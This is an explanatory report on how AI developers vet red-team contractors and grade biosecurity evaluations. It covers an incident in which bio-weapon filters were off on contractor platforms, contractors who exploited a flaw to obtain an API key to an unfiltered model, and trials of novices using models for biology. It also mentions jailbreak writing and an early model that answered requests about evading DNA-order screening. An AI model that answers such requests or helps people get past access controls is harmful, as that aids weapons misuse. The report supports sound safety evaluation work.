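AI-written grades are especially bad value because the buyer pays for a specialist but gets an LLM judge, and doesn't know to treat the results with the caution that an LLM judge's grades usually need.

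### Contractors with unfiltered models

Vetting also matters because testers sometimes work with models whose safeguards are off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes a case in which Anthropic lost track of this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), between May 2025 and April 2026 Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not cover the platforms on which contractors rated and tested its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

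The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have alerted someone to suspicious conversations. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers.

Anthropic had left the vetting to outside vendors, many of which had screening too weak to stop even relatively unsophisticated people who wanted a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed.

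After discovering the gap, Anthropic used one of its models to review everything people had typed during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both good and bad uses. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

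The review is fairly reassuring about the 62 and less so about the red teaming. It found nothing in 30 of the 378 conversations, but at the usual 95% level, there could still be as many as 35 bad ones in the whole group. Bad conversations are also very hard to recognise, because asking a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous is part of an honest red teamer's job, and a dishonest one would use the same words. The conversation alone may not be enough to tell them apart, so the buyer has to rely on checking people beforehand and limiting what they can access.

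In a separate incident, a few contractors at labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly, and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models at the time, which was available to them without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the incident through an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it unlikely that the contractors used the model for biological weapons and worries more that somebody could have used its answers to train a competing model. thezvi also shares Anthropic's main concern about the missing filters, that similar mistakes probably exist elsewhere unnoticed.

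Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, since it probably isn't the only developer with such a problem. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

Developers can't always keep outsiders away from unfiltered models. The EU's Code of Practice expects evaluation teams to have the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, because filters can hide the underlying model's capabilities. But developers seldom have a good reason to give that version to thousands of people. A buyer can reserve it for a few named specialists and record everything they do with it. Someone who didn't write the prompts should read those records.

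### Which parts of the work generalists can do

The case for generalists is strongest when a system's testers resemble its users. A crowd brings more languages, jobs, and bad experiences than a panel of ten experts, and some failures appear only when somebody phrases a question as an ordinary user would. Generalists are also cheaper. At the $15 to $19 an hour that Anthropic paid in 2022, $400 buys more than 20 hours of a generalist's time, or one hour with the best-paid attorneys in the listings.

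The price advantage is shrinking, however, because software can now do much of what crowds used to do. An automated attacker such as OpenAI's GPT-Red can produce thousands of variations on an attack, so there's little point in paying people to fill in templates. Generalists are still useful for their variety, which a buyer loses by giving them all the same script.

Their main weakness is judgment in fields they don't know, and this affects some parts of a test much more than others:

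| Part of the work | Everyday harms, such as insults or bad travel advice | High-severity domains |
|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks | Yes, if the pay doesn't reward templates | The jailbreak only, with a specialist writing the dangerous question |
| Running attacks | Yes | Yes, on a model with its filters and logging switched on |
| Grading answers | Yes, with a narrow question and several graders | No, except to separate refusals from answers |

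Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties already divide the writing this way. But jailbreaking takes attack skill, and the 2022 study suggests that most generalists lack it, so the buyer should test generalists on this skill before choosing them.

Whether a harm is "everyday" depends on the person judging it as well as on the harm. The South Korean participants were the right people to judge insults about their universities, but a random panel of labellers from another country would not have been.

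A buyer can do the most damage by economising on grading, and the damage is hard to see afterwards. In a hypothetical example, a test produces 2,000 conversations about pathogens, 20 of which contain dangerous help. Generalists pick out the 300 that look most alarming, and specialists read those. If the 300 include 14 of the dangerous ones, the final report will describe 14 serious findings and look thorough. The other six will be among the 1,700 conversations that no specialist read. If a specialist then read a random tenth of those, the chance of finding at least one of the six would be only 47% (1 − 0.9^6).

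It is safer to give the generalists a question they can answer without guessing about virology. They can forward every conversation in which the model gave any information on the subject, however harmless it looks, and set aside only the plain refusals. If that leaves 700 conversations, all 20 dangerous ones should be among them.

But then the specialists have 700 conversations to read. At an hour and a half each, roughly the pace of the graders in *SciHazard*, this would take 1,050 hours. A buyer who can afford 150 hours of specialist grading can have about 100 conversations graded properly, and would do better to spend the rest of the money on fewer, well-chosen attacks than on 2,000 conversations that mostly go unread.

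## The novice biology trials and whether AI help can replace specialists

A labelling company could offer to save a buyer the cost of specialists by having generalists write and grade the biology tests with help from a strong language model. Models already outscore most virologists on written questions about virology, which makes the idea more plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it directly. The closest evidence comes from trials in which people with little biological training attempted difficult biology with a model's help.

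### Models against virologists

In 2025, SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test had 322 multiple-choice questions, and 57 expert virologists helped to develop it. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% overall and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their specialities.

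The virologists' 22% score understates their expertise because the scoring is strict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain that each question lists 4 to 10 statements and that a correct answer must pick out every true one. If a question has five statements and a person judges each independently, a score of 22% means judging about 74% of the statements correctly (0.74^5 = 0.22), and o3's 44% means about 85%. Graders often judge one claim at a time, so the 11-point gap in accuracy per statement may be a better guide to grading ability than the twofold gap in scores.

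Models had improved very quickly before then. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions had more than quadrupled. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on 2 December 2026, describes OpenAI's newest model as highly capable across its biology benchmarks, with mixed changes from earlier models and no sudden jump.

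A buyer given a VCT score should ask which version of the test it came from. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full test of 279 questions but reports results only for the 107 that don't need images. It also says the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can answer practical virology questions, but it doesn't show that the model can judge whether a particular answer would help someone make a weapon.

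Models are less dependable with pictures. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests how well models read scientific images, and the best model answered only 64% of the 161 tasks correctly on all three attempts. A generalist who relied on a model to interpret a photograph of a cell culture would often get a wrong answer.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and Knight's study, by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, comes closest to the labelling company's proposal. Ten people who had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology worked on written biology questions over two months. They alternated between using only the internet and using the internet plus several leading models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one longer coding task each, with or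 without the models.

Across all the tests, the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the VCT, novices averaged 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them.

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the tests, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. These are the scores for three of the four:

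| Test | Subject | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Fixing virology procedures | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory techniques | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The top two rows don't prove that generalists can replace specialists, though a salesperson could quote them as proof. The novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had only 15 to 30. The experts also couldn't use a model, but a buyer who hired a virologist would probably allow one. The study had no group of experts with models, so it can't show whether a specialist's knowledge still adds anything when novices and specialists have the same help.

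The novices often scored lower than the models alone. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the models scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some novices were rejecting the models' correct answers.

One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found questions from this exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The result is therefore weak evidence that a novice improves on the model.

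Bean, Payne and colleagues studied a similar case in medicine in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and assigned some of the participants a model to consult. The models could identify the conditions on their own, but people struggled to use them effectively.

This is a problem for anyone selling AI-assisted generalists. If the generalist makes the model's judgment worse, the buyer would get better grades from the model alone, at far lower cost. But the buyer would then be relying on an LLM judge, and in *FUSE* an LLM judge's harm scores differed considerably from the experts'.

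### Novices in a laboratory

Written answers may be weak evidence of whether someone could carry out the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading models as well as the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many probably knew more biology than a typical labeller.

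Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four participants with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to show that the models didn't help. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

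Other results from the trial lean towards a modest benefit. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range extends from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the results.

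The obvious explanation was that models can't teach hand skills. This fits with the participants' ratings, since both those who had models and those who didn't rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Wrong advice at the desk

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They went back to the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks and concentrated on a step that a person with good advice could do at a desk, without any manual skill. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them.

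According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials asked for the right ones. But many asked for several fragments, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four others had the right fragments but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

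The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original count. More than half of those who requested materials had made a mistake on paper that ruined their last attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, although some of the mistakes may have been the participants' own.

The drop from 56 to 33 correct choices is also a lesson for people who grade AI transcripts. An order that contains the right fragments looks correct until someone checks what the person did with it. Similarly, a grader with a checklist could give full marks to an answer that mentions the right step alongside three wrong ones.

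Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in the trial. The 2026 models also handle poorly written prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. This could help generalists most, because they often don't know the technical terms that a good prompt needs. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models could well show a larger benefit, so buyers shouldn't treat the 2025 result as proof that AI-assisted generalists will fail.

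### Whether the novices noticed

A grader has to notice errors that a trial participant could miss and still succeed. The evidence on this skill is less encouraging for the labelling company's plan.

The 27 people with the wrong fragments were still using them in their last attempt before they gave up or the eight weeks ran out. The trial offered to sequence participants' DNA and return the results within a day, so those who got that far could find out that something was wrong. Someone grading a transcript has no similar way to find out. The notebooks don't show what each person suspected, and some may have known they had made a mistake without knowing which one.

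Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became more sceptical, rating them as less helpful, while those without models became more confident that a model would have helped. But general scepticism isn't enough for a grader to know which answer to distrust. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong or incomplete response, or to know what to ask next.

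About 83% of the novices in the computer study who had access to models mentioned verifying a model's output at least once, according to an AI system that classified their notes. One participant got an answer from Claude that water would work in a procedure and one from Gemini that it could make the cells come loose. The participant noticed the contradiction and looked for other sources. A generalist can use this sensible method without knowing any virology, but it works only when the models' answers conflict.

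The novices' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with models scored about 45% on average, and those without scored about 35%. So a buyer can't safely have generalists grade the transcripts they feel sure about and pass the rest to specialists. Grading is usually simpler than answering these questions, so the error rate might be lower, but the buyer would have to measure it.

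Even researchers find this kind of error hard to spot. In an article on lessons from the laboratory trial, METR (2026) asks how anyone can go through hundreds of pages to find where the models gave wrong advice. SecureBio and RAND published their findings on the fragments more than eight months after the trial's results came out.

Using a model may also make people less willing to work things out for themselves. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The trials didn't involve grading, and they measured what people did after the AI was taken away. Still, a buyer who wants someone to double-check AI-assisted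 grades without AI should probably choose a person who hasn't just been using it.

### From answering questions to grading answers

These trials tested novices as users of AI models, and grading answers can be easier than producing them. There is a hint of this in the computer study, where researchers gave novices the key scientific paper for a long virology task. Those without models (58%) did about as well as those with them (53%). As a reference, the paper may have supplied most of what the models would have added.

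But a grader must also judge how much an answer would help an attacker, and a model that answers questions well may still judge this poorly. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports that AI judges agreed only weakly with 6,749 scientists who rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Ratings of novelty and plausibility are partly a matter of taste, so AI judges may be better at judging whether a laboratory procedure would work.

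A bigger difficulty is that the model helping the grader may make the same errors as the model under test. Suppose a test produces 100 procedures that look dangerous, but 40 of them contain a mistake that would make them useless. A helper whose errors are unrelated to the tested model's might catch 80% of those mistakes, leaving eight false alarms. If the helper would make the same mistake in half of the 40 cases, it catches none of those 20 and 80% of the other 20, leaving 24 false alarms. The generalist can't correct for this, and asking the same helper again is unlikely to reveal the problem.

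Using a helper from another company should reduce the overlap, though models trained on the same textbooks and websites may still share some errors. But developers usually test a model just before release, when it may have more expertise than any helper on the market. The outside helper could then label a correct and dangerous answer as nonsense, and the generalist would clear it.

The AI helper may also refuse to discuss the material. About 90% of the novices with models in the computer study showed no sign of trouble with safeguards, but those models date from 2025. The VCT also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, while a grader has to ask about hazardous answers. If the supplier gets around refusals by giving its generalists a helper without filters, it takes the same risk Anthropic took with its contractors.

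Writing tests raises the same doubts, and neither trial covered it. A model can draft hundreds of questions about viruses in an hour, but a generalist can't tell whether the marking scheme is right or which questions matter. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of what a specialist adds. SecureBio tried a set of requests about evading screening, presumably the checks that companies make on DNA orders. An early version of the model, with its separate biological filters off, rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Thinking of the requests took some knowledge of biosecurity, though anyone could have seen that the early version had answered.

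### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would have specialists, generalists, and generalists with a model grade the same transcripts, without knowing which AI system produced each one. Testing specialists with a model would also show whether expertise still matters when everyone has help, and testing the model alone would show whether the generalist contributes anything. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* similarly argues that measuring only the model can mislead, because what matters is how the person and the model behave together.

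The organisers would need correct grades to compare everyone with, and these couldn't come from the specialists' majority opinion, because the specialists would then win by definition. They could use harmless procedures that a laboratory has already tried, some with planted errors, so that the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For dangerous material, which nobody should try, a separate panel of senior experts could agree on the grades beforehand and write down its reasons.

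The most important result would be the share of dangerous transcripts that each group missed. The organisers should also record false alarms, time spent, and how sure each grader was. To measure shared errors, they could give half of the assisted generalists the model that wrote the transcripts and the other half a model from a different company.

If specialists catch 90% of dangerous transcripts and assisted generalists catch 80%, the experiment would need roughly 200 such transcripts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer may be enough if the two groups tend to miss the same ones. A small experiment could easily find "no significant difference" between groups whose catch rates differ widely, just as the laboratory trial could have missed a real benefit.

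Adding 200 harmless transcripts would bring the total to 400. A specialist who spent an hour and a half on each would need 600 hours to read them all. Even at $400 an hour, that would cost $240,000, about an eighth of the $1.9 million that METR gives as the cost of the laboratory trial. Having a second specialist read every transcript would double the cost, and the other groups would add to it. A developer that tests every new model could recover the money quickly if assisted generalists turned out to be good enough.

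A single buyer can run a smaller version before accepting a labelling company's offer. The buyer takes 40 transcripts that specialists have already graded, ten of them dangerous, and has the company's generalists grade them with whatever model they would use on the job. If the generalists miss two or three of the ten, the buyer has a good reason to refuse. If they find all ten, they could still miss up to about a quarter of other dangerous transcripts, at the 95% confidence level (0.74^10 is about 5%).
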